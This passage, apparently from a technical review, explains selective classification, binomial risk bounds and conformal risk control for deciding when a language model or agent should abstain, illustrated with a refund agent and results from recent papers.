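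Noisy labels make it impossible to guarantee zero error. A later paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, guarantees only that the learner matches the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. If the best available refund rule is wrong on 10% of the requests the learner answers, the learner may be too. The method also has to find the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which is often computationally infeasible.

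### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv drop the realizability assumption. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, works with any trained classifier, any confidence score and m labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. The user picks a target selective risk and an allowed probability of failure, δ.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case as a trial threshold. Count the cases that reach it, n, and the errors among them, k.
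3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk from n and k, allowing a failure probability of δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining less confident cases. Otherwise try a stricter one in the same way.
5. After log₂ m trials, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 2,000 labelled cases, the search takes 11 trials. The user still has to check the returned bound, because it can be far from the target if the score ranks cases badly.

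The upper bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. At a fixed threshold, each labelled case is either handed over, decided correctly or decided wrongly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which applies the bound to language models, proves that among n decided cases the number of errors follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the selective risk. The upper bound is the value b that solves

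Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be exactly δ. Any higher rate would make so few errors even less likely. Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact, and simpler formulas can be much looser. For 300 decisions without an error at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson gives a bound of 1.0%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 7.1%.

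Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method in 2017 on image classifiers, with δ set at 0.1%. Their confidence score was the highest probability the network gave to any class. The table shows the answer rate on fresh test images for each guaranteed limit on selective risk. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. "Top-5" counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five the network ranked highest.

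| Task | 2% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 96% | not needed |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 45% | 60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 26% | 49% | 65% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 network | 59% | 88% | not tested |

The error rate on the test images stayed below the bound in all 38 reported settings. On CIFAR-10, the system could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while answering 79% of the images. The network's error rate without abstention was about 6.5%, so Kotte's minimum abstention rate for a 1% target is 5.5%, but the system abstained on 21%. Most of the gap comes from the confidence score, which ranked some correct answers below wrong ones, and the rest from the margin that the bound adds.

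### The refund agent's numbers

Suppose the shop fixes a threshold of 0.9 before it looks at any labels. In the calibration set, 300 requests reach the threshold, and the agent decides all of them correctly. Solving (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives b = 0.99%, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence that its selective risk is at most about 1%. A few errors would raise this bound considerably, as would trying several thresholds and keeping the one that looks best.

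| Errors in 300 decisions | Observed error rate | Bound, one threshold fixed in advance | Bound, best of 10 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 1.75% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 2.45% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 3.61% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.47% | 4.65% |

With a single threshold, the shop can meet a 3% target if it sees three errors, but a fourth raises the bound to 3.03%.

The last column allows each of the ten thresholds a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, because testing several candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten versions of the agent each had a true error rate of just over 1% and were each tested on a separate set of 300 cases, any one version would have about a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one made none would be about 40%. If a shop picked that version and reported a 1% bound, the bound would be wrong. Ten thresholds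 on the same calibration set share many cases, so the risk is smaller, but dividing δ by ten is safe however much they overlap.

The penalty grows slowly with the number of thresholds. For 300 decisions without an error, the bound is 1.78% with 11 thresholds and 3.47% with 2,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore use a search that tries only a few. However, their search uses the labels to choose each next threshold, while their proof treats each threshold as fixed beforehand. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* avoids this problem by listing its candidate thresholds in advance and correcting for the whole list.

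### How the guarantee fails

**Tuning and certifying on the same data.** Scanning every possible threshold and keeping the loosest one whose observed error rate meets the target can produce a threshold that misses the target on new data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a published rule of this kind fails, even though all the data are independent draws from one distribution. As the threshold loosens, the observed error rate falls a little with each correct answer and jumps with each wrong one, so the loosest threshold that passes may do so because of a lucky run of correct answers.

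Wang and colleagues use separate data to certify a cautious threshold, then use the calibration data to loosen it by a limited number of cases. The limit depends on how much room the cautious threshold leaves below the target risk. Suppose it gives an answer rate of 60% and a selective risk of 1%, and the target is 3%. Even if the shop knows those figures exactly, their formula lets it loosen the threshold by at most 24 cases in a calibration set of 2,000, which adds about 1.2 percentage points to the answer rate. Their guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets.

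**Inputs from a new distribution.** January's returns can invalidate the binomial bound, just as they break exchangeability. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a separate selector to abstain where the model's confidence estimates are unreliable, using artificially altered data so that it learns to cope with change. On image classification and lung cancer risk, the confidence estimates for the inputs it accepted typically had 18% to 25% less error than with ordinary confidence thresholds. They give no guarantee for changes unlike the ones they simulated.

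Tests on a new distribution can also look more reassuring than they are. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) calibrated on ImageNet and tested on a newer set of images, where the model's accuracy was 10.9 points lower. None of their ten runs broke the limits, but by the same exact binomial bound used for refunds, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Yu and Liu therefore claim no guarantee for new distributions.

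**A low average risk can hide a high-risk subgroup.** Suppose that 80 of the refund agent's 800 decisions concern electronics, and that it gets 16 of those wrong but only eight of the other 720. Its selective risk is 3% overall, but 20% on electronics and 1.1% on everything else. A stricter threshold for all decisions may not help, since the agent could be just as confident about electronics as about anything else.

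The shop can set a separate threshold for each group. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposed this for classes, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) pursues it for groups of inputs to language models. Each group then needs its own labelled cases. To claim an error rate of at most 1% for all five groups at once with 95% confidence, the shop would need 459 decisions without an error in each group, or 2,295 in total. The same claim about the overall average would need only 299. The shop also has to know which groups to look for.

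**A risk bound without an answer rate.** Li shows that a system can lower its reported risk without making better predictions, and tracks where each of the underlying model's errors goes. If the refund agent would be wrong on 200 of 1,000 requests, then for each of those requests either the agent acts on its error, staff receive the request, or a looser definition of "correct" hides the error. If the shop checks only whether the agent was right to pay, not whether it paid the right amount, the report will miss some errors that still leave customers with the wrong sum.

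A model can legitimately give a less precise answer if the user can see the loss of precision. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific* (2026) makes uncertain statements in long texts vaguer and calibrates the threshold for doing so. Its guarantee allows the risk to exceed the target by a small fixed amount.

### Certifying risk and answer rate together

The answer rate is easier to certify than the risk because the shop needs no labels, only a count of how often the agent decides. For a threshold fixed beforehand and m new requests, Li subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) from the observed answer rate. If the agent decides 1,460 of 2,000 requests, or 73%, the shop can claim an answer rate of at least 70.3% with 95% confidence. But Li's limits on risk and answer rate involve different sources of chance, so he can't combine them at a single confidence level.

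Yu and Liu can, and they include a third quantity, utility, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining. They use one part of the data to train the model and the confidence score, a second to choose the targets and a list of candidate settings, and a third only for certification. For each candidate, the procedure then does the following.

1. Give each certification case a value of 1 − α if the system answers wrongly, −α if it answers correctly and 0 if it abstains, where α is the target for selective risk. The average is zero or less exactly when the error rate among the answers is at most α.
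2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true average. The candidate passes if the bound is zero or less.
3. Compute a lower binomial bound on the answer rate. The candidate passes if it is at or above the required minimum.

Among the candidates that pass both tests, the procedure picks the one with the highest lower bound on utility. If none passes, it returns "INFEASIBLE". All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so they also hold for the candidate the procedure picks.

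Yu and Liu mainly compare their method with a standard certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality. In a test on COCO, a set of photos in which the system labels every pixel, they allowed 10% of pixels to be wrong on average. Their method certified a median answer rate of 22%, and the standard certificate could not certify any answers. It returned "INFEASIBLE" for one of the 30 random splits of the data. On ADE20K, a smaller set of the same kind, the standard certificate did better by 4 to 11 percentage points. That set also had fewer samples than Yu and Liu's theorem requires.

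For right-or-wrong decisions, a shop can do better than Yu and Liu's formula by using two binomial bounds. Suppose it tries ten thresholds on 2,000 labelled requests, the agent decides 1,600 of them at one threshold, and the target is a selective risk of 3% with 95% confidence. Yu and Liu's formula accepts that threshold if the agent makes at most 11 errors. If the shop instead splits the 5% failure probability equally between an upper binomial bound on selective risk and a lower one on the answer rate, it can accept the threshold with up to about 29 errors and claim an answer rate of at least 77%. Yu and Liu's more general method is useful when errors come in degrees, such as the share of pixels that a system mislabels or the amount by which a refund is wrong.

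## Conformal prediction with abstention

The binomial bounds in selective classification assume that cases are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s, assumes only that cases are exchangeable. In its basic form it returns a set of candidate answers instead of abstaining, so the user needs a rule for turning that set into a decision. The simplest rule, acting whenever the set has one member, allows more errors than the stated error rate suggests.

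### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, starts with a trained model and n calibration cases. Suppose the refund agent chooses between a full refund, a partial refund and a denial, and gives each a probability. The shop has 999 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so α is 10%.

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A common one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
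2. Compute the score of the right answer for each calibration case.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 900th of the 999 scores. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is 0.75 or lower, which means every answer with a probability of at least 25%.

If the agent assigns a 96% probability to a full refund for an unopened kettle, the prediction set contains only the full refund. For a scratched table, the agent might assign 45% to a full refund, 40% to a partial refund and 15% to a denial. The set then contains both kinds of refund.

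Coverage follows from an argument about ranks. Score the right answer to the new case as well, which makes 1,000 scores. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. When it is, it can't exceed the 900th calibration score, and so the set includes the right answer. (Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 percentage points here.)

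The 90% is an average over calibration sets. If the cases are also independent draws, about 95% of calibration sets of this size give coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 calibration cases, the range widens to 83% to 95%.

### Acting on single-member sets

An agent has to make one decision, so it seems natural to act when the set has one member and abstain otherwise. The 90% applies to all the sets together, including those on which the agent abstains, so the agent may be right less than 90% of the time when it acts.

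Suppose an agent can only pay or deny each request, and abstains when the prediction set contains both answers. Out of 1,000 requests, 500 produce a set with both answers and 500 produce a set with one. Coverage of 90% allows the sets to miss the right answer 100 times. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so any misses must be among the 500 requests the agent decides, and up to 20% of those decisions can be wrong.

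Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the general formula for two possible answers:

error rate among single-member sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-member sets

The formula holds exactly when the chance of a miss is exactly α. With three or more answers, a set of two can also miss, so the formula gives an upper limit. Earlier papers on this rule used several formulas, and the nearly correct ones ignored variation between calibration sets.

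The formula includes empty sets because an empty set always misses. If 50 of the 1,000 sets were empty, they would account for half of the 100 permitted misses. An empty set means that neither answer resembles the past cases, which suggests that the request is novel. A set with both answers suggests an ambiguous request.

The formula doesn't use labels, so a shop can use it to estimate the error rate on new requests. If α is 10% and 1,000 requests produce 30 empty sets and 700 single-member sets, the estimate is (100 − 30)/700, or 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that such estimates are noisy when α is large. They also found that some answer rates can't be reached by changing α. With a simple classifier on a chemical dataset, no value of α produced more than about 40% single-member sets.

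*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) produces single-member sets more often while keeping the coverage guarantee. If the share of such sets rose from 50% to 80%, the upper bound on their error rate would fall from 20% to 12.5%, still above the 10% a user might expect.

### Conformal risk control

A shop can also skip the sets and calibrate the decision to answer directly. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, works for any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the agent answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, so the average loss is the joint error rate. The shop uses the loosest threshold for which

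(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the accepted errors are the wrong answers in the calibration set that reach the threshold. With 999 calibration cases and a risk budget of 1%, nine accepted errors give 10/1,000, which is exactly 1%. A tenth would break the budget.

The proof extends the argument about ranks. If the shop could include the new case in the calibration set, it could choose the loosest threshold that accepts at most 10 errors among all 1,000 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the accepted errors is at most 1%. But the shop doesn't know whether the agent is wrong about the new case, so the rule counts it as an error, which explains the "+ 1". The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold can't turn an abstention into an accepted error.

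The guarantee limits the joint error rate, the share of all cases in which the agent answers and is wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher. If only 200 of the 999 calibration cases reach the threshold and nine of those are errors, 4.5% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the agent has met its 1% limit.

| Calibration cases accepted, out of 999 | Accepted errors | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
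|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 9 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9% | 18% |

Even 4.5% is only the observed rate, from nine errors in 200 decisions. If the shop had fixed the threshold in advance, it could use the binomial bound to claim with 95% confidence that its selective risk is at most about 7.7%.

Like coverage, the limit on the joint error rate holds on average over calibration sets. If the agent's error rate without abstention is well above 1% and the cases are independent draws, the rule picks a threshold whose true joint error rate is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.6% for about 5%. A shop that wants 95% confidence that its own joint error rate is at most 1% can accept only four errors in its calibration set instead of nine.

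The rule also has a minimum risk budget of 1/(n + 1), because the left side of the inequality has that value even with no accepted errors. A shop that sets a smaller budget has to abstain on everything. The table compares this minimum with the number of error-free decisions that the binomial bound requires for the same limit on selective risk.

| Risk budget | Calibration cases needed for conformal risk control | Error-free decisions needed for a selective risk within budget, at 95% confidence |
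|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The last column counts only cases the agent decided, so a shop whose agent abstains often would need to label even more.

Conformal risk control can also make it reasonable to act on single-member sets, if the loss measures the consequences of acting. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a cheap or very helpful model with a more cautious "guardian", which can be another model or a person. The first model scores the possible actions and keeps those whose scores are within a calibrated distance of the highest. If only one action remains, the system takes it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the remaining actions. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any available action minus its highest score for any action the first model kept. The guarantee limits the average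 loss over all requests, so the average loss on requests that the first model handles alone can exceed that limit.

### Limiting the error share among accepted answers

Conformal risk control can't simply use selective risk as its loss, because selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 10 answers, one of them wrong, and a looser one accepts the same 10 plus 10 correct ones. Selective risk is 10% at the strict threshold and 5% at the looser one, so the last step of conformal risk control's proof fails. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, note that for the same reason, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search can miss a threshold that would meet the target.

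Yu and Liu's certificate avoids this problem by using an average over all cases that is zero or less exactly when selective risk meets its target. But Wang and colleagues show that if this average is above zero by β, selective risk exceeds its target by β divided by the answer rate. A small excess in the average therefore becomes a large excess in selective risk when the system rarely answers. At an answer rate of 20%, for example, an excess of 0.5 percentage points puts selective risk 2.5 points over target.

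Wang and colleagues' cautious starting threshold therefore needs a reserve, equal to its answer rate times the gap between its selective risk and the target. Even a threshold that answers 5% of requests without errors has a reserve of only 0.15 percentage points against a 3% target, which leaves almost no room to loosen it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a simpler calibration rule, but it controls the error share only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

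### Why there is no guarantee for each individual input

Without further assumptions, none of these methods can limit the chance that the decision on a particular request is wrong. If no two requests are exactly alike, the calibration data could look the same whether the right decision on this request was to pay or to deny. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for this request, whatever the distribution, would therefore have to include "pay" and "deny" in its prediction set at least 90% of the time each, so both would be in the set at least 80% of the time. An agent that acts only on single-member sets would then abstain on at least 80% of requests, including easy ones.

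A shop can get guarantees for groups that it chooses in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe "Mondrian" conformal prediction, which compares a case only with calibration cases from the same group. The groups may depend on the right answer, so the shop can require 90% coverage separately for requests it should pay and requests it should deny. If the 90% target applied only overall and 92% of requests were valid, a set that always contained only "pay" would meet the target but miss every invalid request.

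Each group also has its own minimum risk budget. With 40 damage claims in the calibration set, the shop can't set the budget for damage claims below 1/41, or about 2.4%. The shop can't use requests with single-member sets as a group, because it doesn't know which requests those are until it has calibrated the threshold.

### From short answers to free text

Two differently worded free-text answers can both be right, so a judge has to decide whether an answer matches the reference. The guarantee covers only the errors that this judge detects.

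Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were among the first to use conformal methods to decide when a language model should abstain. They had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once, then ten more times with more randomness. The confidence score was the model's own estimate of how many of the ten answers agreed with the first, and conformal risk control set the threshold for abstaining. The guarantee therefore limits the joint error rate on average over calibration sets, if the questions are exchangeable.

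The test used 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% risk budget and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 8.2% of the test questions wrongly (the joint error rate) and abstained on 11.7%. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions, was therefore about 9.3%. This is close to the joint error rate because the system answered most questions. When the score was the probability of the answer's exact text, the system abstained on 21.9% of questions with a similar joint error rate.

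Very small calibration sets gave erratic results. With 15 calibration questions, a 10% budget allows no accepted errors, and the system abstained on about half of the test questions on average over ten draws. With 20, the budget allows one accepted error, and the system abstained on about 12%.

Gemini Pro itself judged the answers to these puzzles by rating how similar each was to the reference, and a rating of 7 or more out of 10 counted as a match. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found four mistakes by the judge. They then applied conformal risk control to the judge too. The formula gives 5/101, so the expected true error rate is at most about five percentage points above the measured one. Added to the measured 8.2%, this means the true joint error rate could be about 13%, which is over the 10% budget. For short trivia answers, a much simpler judge checked whether the answer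 contained at least half of the reference's words. It made no mistakes in 100 checks, so the allowance was only one percentage point.

More recent methods mostly limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) object in *COIN* that prediction sets usually contain wrong candidates, so their method returns one answer or none. It applies the binomial bound to the accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* does the same, and counts an answer to an open question as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. With a target error rate of 10%, the language model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 16.7% of trivia questions and got 9.1% of the rest wrong. Its error rate without abstention was 12.5%, so by Kotte's formula it had to abstain on at least 2.8% of questions. It abstained on more than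 that, again mainly because the confidence score ranked answers imperfectly.

These figures come from a looser procedure than the one the theorem covers. The experiments tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold, rather than a list fixed in advance, and omitted the correction for trying many thresholds, on the grounds that selective risk nearly always falls as the threshold gets stricter. The paper also states that it assumes exchangeability, but its binomial proof uses independent draws.

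Under the guarantee in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention*, a calibration that finds no acceptable threshold also counts as a success. With Vicuna-13B, an older and weaker model, and a 5% error target on common-sense questions, calibration found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the average error rate among accepted answers was 5.5%. A 95% confidence level therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the thresholds a method returns will meet the target. If a method rarely returns a threshold, those it does return may have passed calibration largely by chance.

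Wagner chooses the thresholds on one part of the data, freezes them, and certifies them on another, which is a cleaner procedure. Wagner sets limits on two risks, wrong answers and attempts at unanswerable questions, and tests each limit with a binomial bound at 95% confidence, so both hold together at 90%. When the only threshold was on whether a question seemed answerable, Wagner could not certify a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any of the five models.

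Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, first fix the answer rate. They set the threshold at a quantile of the n calibration scores, which requires no labels. If the data are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the answer rate is within 1/(n + 1) of its target. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the threshold accepts 500 answers, including 75% of the correct ones. Then 450 of the 500 accepted answers, or 90%, are correct.

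This calculation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 57% instead of 60%, the result would be 85.5% instead of 90%. The formula is therefore closer to an estimate, though Xu and colleagues present it as a guarantee.

The experiments covered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of questions. The confidence score uses signals from inside the model to estimate how far its stored knowledge shaped the answer. On average, 75.0% of the accepted answers were correct, the best result among the scores compared, but this is a measured average, not a guaranteed minimum. A similarity model graded each answer first, and an answer it rejected still counted as correct if GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both judged it correct. Because this second check can only change a grade from wrong to correct, any mistakes in it would raise the reported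 accuracy.

Longer texts are harder because a biography may contain dozens of claims, and one false claim is enough to mislead. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto deletes claims with low confidence scores. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that such deletions can leave a text incoherent or incomplete. Their system works with whole responses instead.

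1. The model writes 20 responses to the prompt.
2. A second model scores each claim, assuming that the claims before it are true. The product of these scores is the score of the response.
3. The system discards every response that scores below a calibrated threshold.
4. It picks at random from the remaining responses and a ready-made "I don't know", which starts with 10% of the total weight.

The system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses pass, 53% of the time if only two pass, and always if none pass.

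Conformal risk control sets the threshold, after an adjustment that stops the loss from rising as the threshold gets stricter. The guarantee limits how often the system returns a text with a false claim, and an abstention counts as factual. It requires exchangeable prompts and is exact when the system picks from its 20 responses. If the system samples differently, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration responses per prompt.

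Emmenegger and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 maths problems, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the claims. The method met its targets on the biographies, and when it answered, its responses kept more claims than filtered responses did. On the maths problems, filtering left a very high share of solutions incomplete once the factuality target reached 60%.

However, the biographies that the new method returned were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the older one. The guarantee allows this because it limits the joint error rate, which is the share of all prompts that receive a text with a false claim. A system that abstains on 60 of 100 prompts, writes 20 fully factual texts and writes 20 with a false claim meets a target of 80% factual, although half of the texts it returns contain a false claim.

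## Choosing a confidence score for a language model

A calibrated threshold stays valid even if the confidence score is bad. The binomial bound and conformal risk control both count errors among the answers that reach a threshold, and that count is correct whatever the score measures. The guarantee in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) also holds for a score that carries no information. Suppose the refund agent would be wrong on 20% of requests and its score is a random number. Its selective risk is then 20% at every threshold, so a shop that wants 5% has to hand over every request.

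### One error target, two scores

Suppose the agent would get 200 of 1,000 requests wrong if it decided them all, and the shop wants a selective risk of at most 5%. The table compares a score that separates right from wrong decisions well with one that barely does.

| Threshold | Good score: decided | Wrong | Selective risk | Poor score: decided | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
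| Strictest | 560 | 10 | 1.8% | 60 | 3 | 5.0% |
| Strict | 755 | 35 | 4.6% | 370 | 60 | 16.2% |
| Loose | 870 | 90 | 10.3% | 700 | 130 | 18.6% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The good score allows an answer rate of 75.5%, and the poor one allows 6%. By Kotte's formula, a perfect score would allow 84%.

These figures don't account for sampling error. If the 1,000 requests were a calibration set and the shop wanted 95% confidence at a threshold fixed in advance, the good score would pass only at the strictest threshold, where 10 errors in 560 decisions give a binomial upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. With the poor score, three errors in 60 decisions give a bound of about 12%, so the agent would have to abstain on every request.

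Researchers usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the scores in the table take only four values each, their AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.56.

Only the order of the scores matters, so a score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that a stricter threshold never raises selective risk if the answers in every band of scores are wrong at least as often as the answers above that band. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) shows that abstention can't improve accuracy at any threshold unless right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

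### Five kinds of score

| Score | How to compute it | Access to the model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the log-probabilities of the words and word fragments in the answer | Output probabilities, which not every provider supplies | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely it is to be right | None | A few words or one more call |
| Agreement | Run the model several times and take the share of runs that give the most common answer | None | One full run per sample |
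| Entropy over meanings | Sample several answers, group those that mean the same and measure how spread out the groups are | None if it only counts samples; some versions use output probabilities | Several samples, plus comparisons between them |
| Classifier on activations | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right | Full access to the internals | Labelled answers for training, then almost none |

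Semantic entropy is entropy over meanings, so it treats "refund it all" and "full refund" as the same answer. If seven of ten samples mean a full refund and three mean a denial, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

Stated confidence is the easiest score to get, but it is often far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them. Picking problems by their estimates favours those the model had overestimated. It still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it resolved, so a threshold on stated confidence can help decide when to abstain.

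Poor ranking is a more serious problem, because no rescaling can fix it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could estimate the success of coding agents built on the same model across 100 software tasks. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% against an actual 35%, and a simple rescaling cut its average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. But rescaling keeps the order of the estimates, so its AUROC stayed at 0.58. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before any work began (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64) than after seeing the finished code (0.51 to 0.58). The differences are within the margin of error, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code made the models more confident.

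Some results are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them gave better probability estimates than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Token probabilities are not clearly better than stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compared the two on agents in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. On short factual questions, token probabilities from the agent's last step had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.66 for stated confidence. On two much harder sets of questions, both had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.62. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one does better can depend on how researchers measure them, even when the answers are identical.

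Classifiers on activations can recover information that the model's stated confidence distorts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of about 93%. A classifier on its activations gave much more accurate probabilities but ranked the forecasts no better (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), so it would not have raised the answer rate on that test. But on questions from one news outlet, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.59. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that the direction in a model's activations that tracks its accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one that tracks its stated confidence.

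### Right answers and answerable questions

The scores above estimate whether an answer is right, not whether the question has an answer. In Wagner's tests, confidence in the answer was a poor guide to unanswerable questions, and classifiers that used the models' activations did much better. On one benchmark, such a classifier recognised unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, though much of this came from the wording, since a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real user questions, where those with false premises look much like the others, the classifier using only words reached 0.59 and the one using activations reached 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 on four models and 0.43, worse than chance, on the fifth.

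To check that these are two signals, Wagner trained a classifier to separate questions the model had answered correctly from unanswerable ones, then tested it on answerable questions the model had got wrong. The classifier grouped these with the correctly answered questions, so it had learned to detect whether a question was answerable, not whether the model's answer was correct.

A shop could use the second signal to decide when to question a customer's claim. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones. Giving that instruction only when the classifier flagged a question lowered the rates to 42% and 14%. Giving it for the same number of randomly chosen questions produced rates of 26% and 20%.

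Combining both signals into one score can raise the answer rate further, but the shop then can't set a separate limit for each kind of failure. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the combined score kept 81% of the correct answers, against 75% for separate thresholds, a difference of only one answer out of the 16 correct answers in the test set.

### Agreement across agent runs

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in their actions as well as their answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Each question required facts from several passages, which the agent could search for and read. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its most common answer was right 82% to 87% of the time. With four or more sequences, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

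Consistency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed question shows less consistency than a randomly chosen successful one. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever measure worked best for each model. The link exists partly because hard questions produce both errors and inconsistency. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, it disappeared for Claude but remained for the other three models.

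Mehta then had the agent answer only when three runs gave the same answer.

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Three runs cost three times as much as one, about $0.03 to $0.15 per question. Taking a majority vote instead of abstaining raised accuracy by at most two points, because the agents tended to repeat their mistakes. Gemini had the highest AUROC, which came from counting different sequences of actions rather than different answers, but it gained little from the agreement rule.

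Mehta presents agreement as needing no calibration set, since it gave about the same trade-off as a conformal threshold. But a shop would still need labelled cases to find out whether three matching runs mean 88% accuracy or 73%. Even when all five runs agreed, GPT-5 was wrong on 9.8% of the questions it answered, so requiring five matching runs would not meet a 5% error target.

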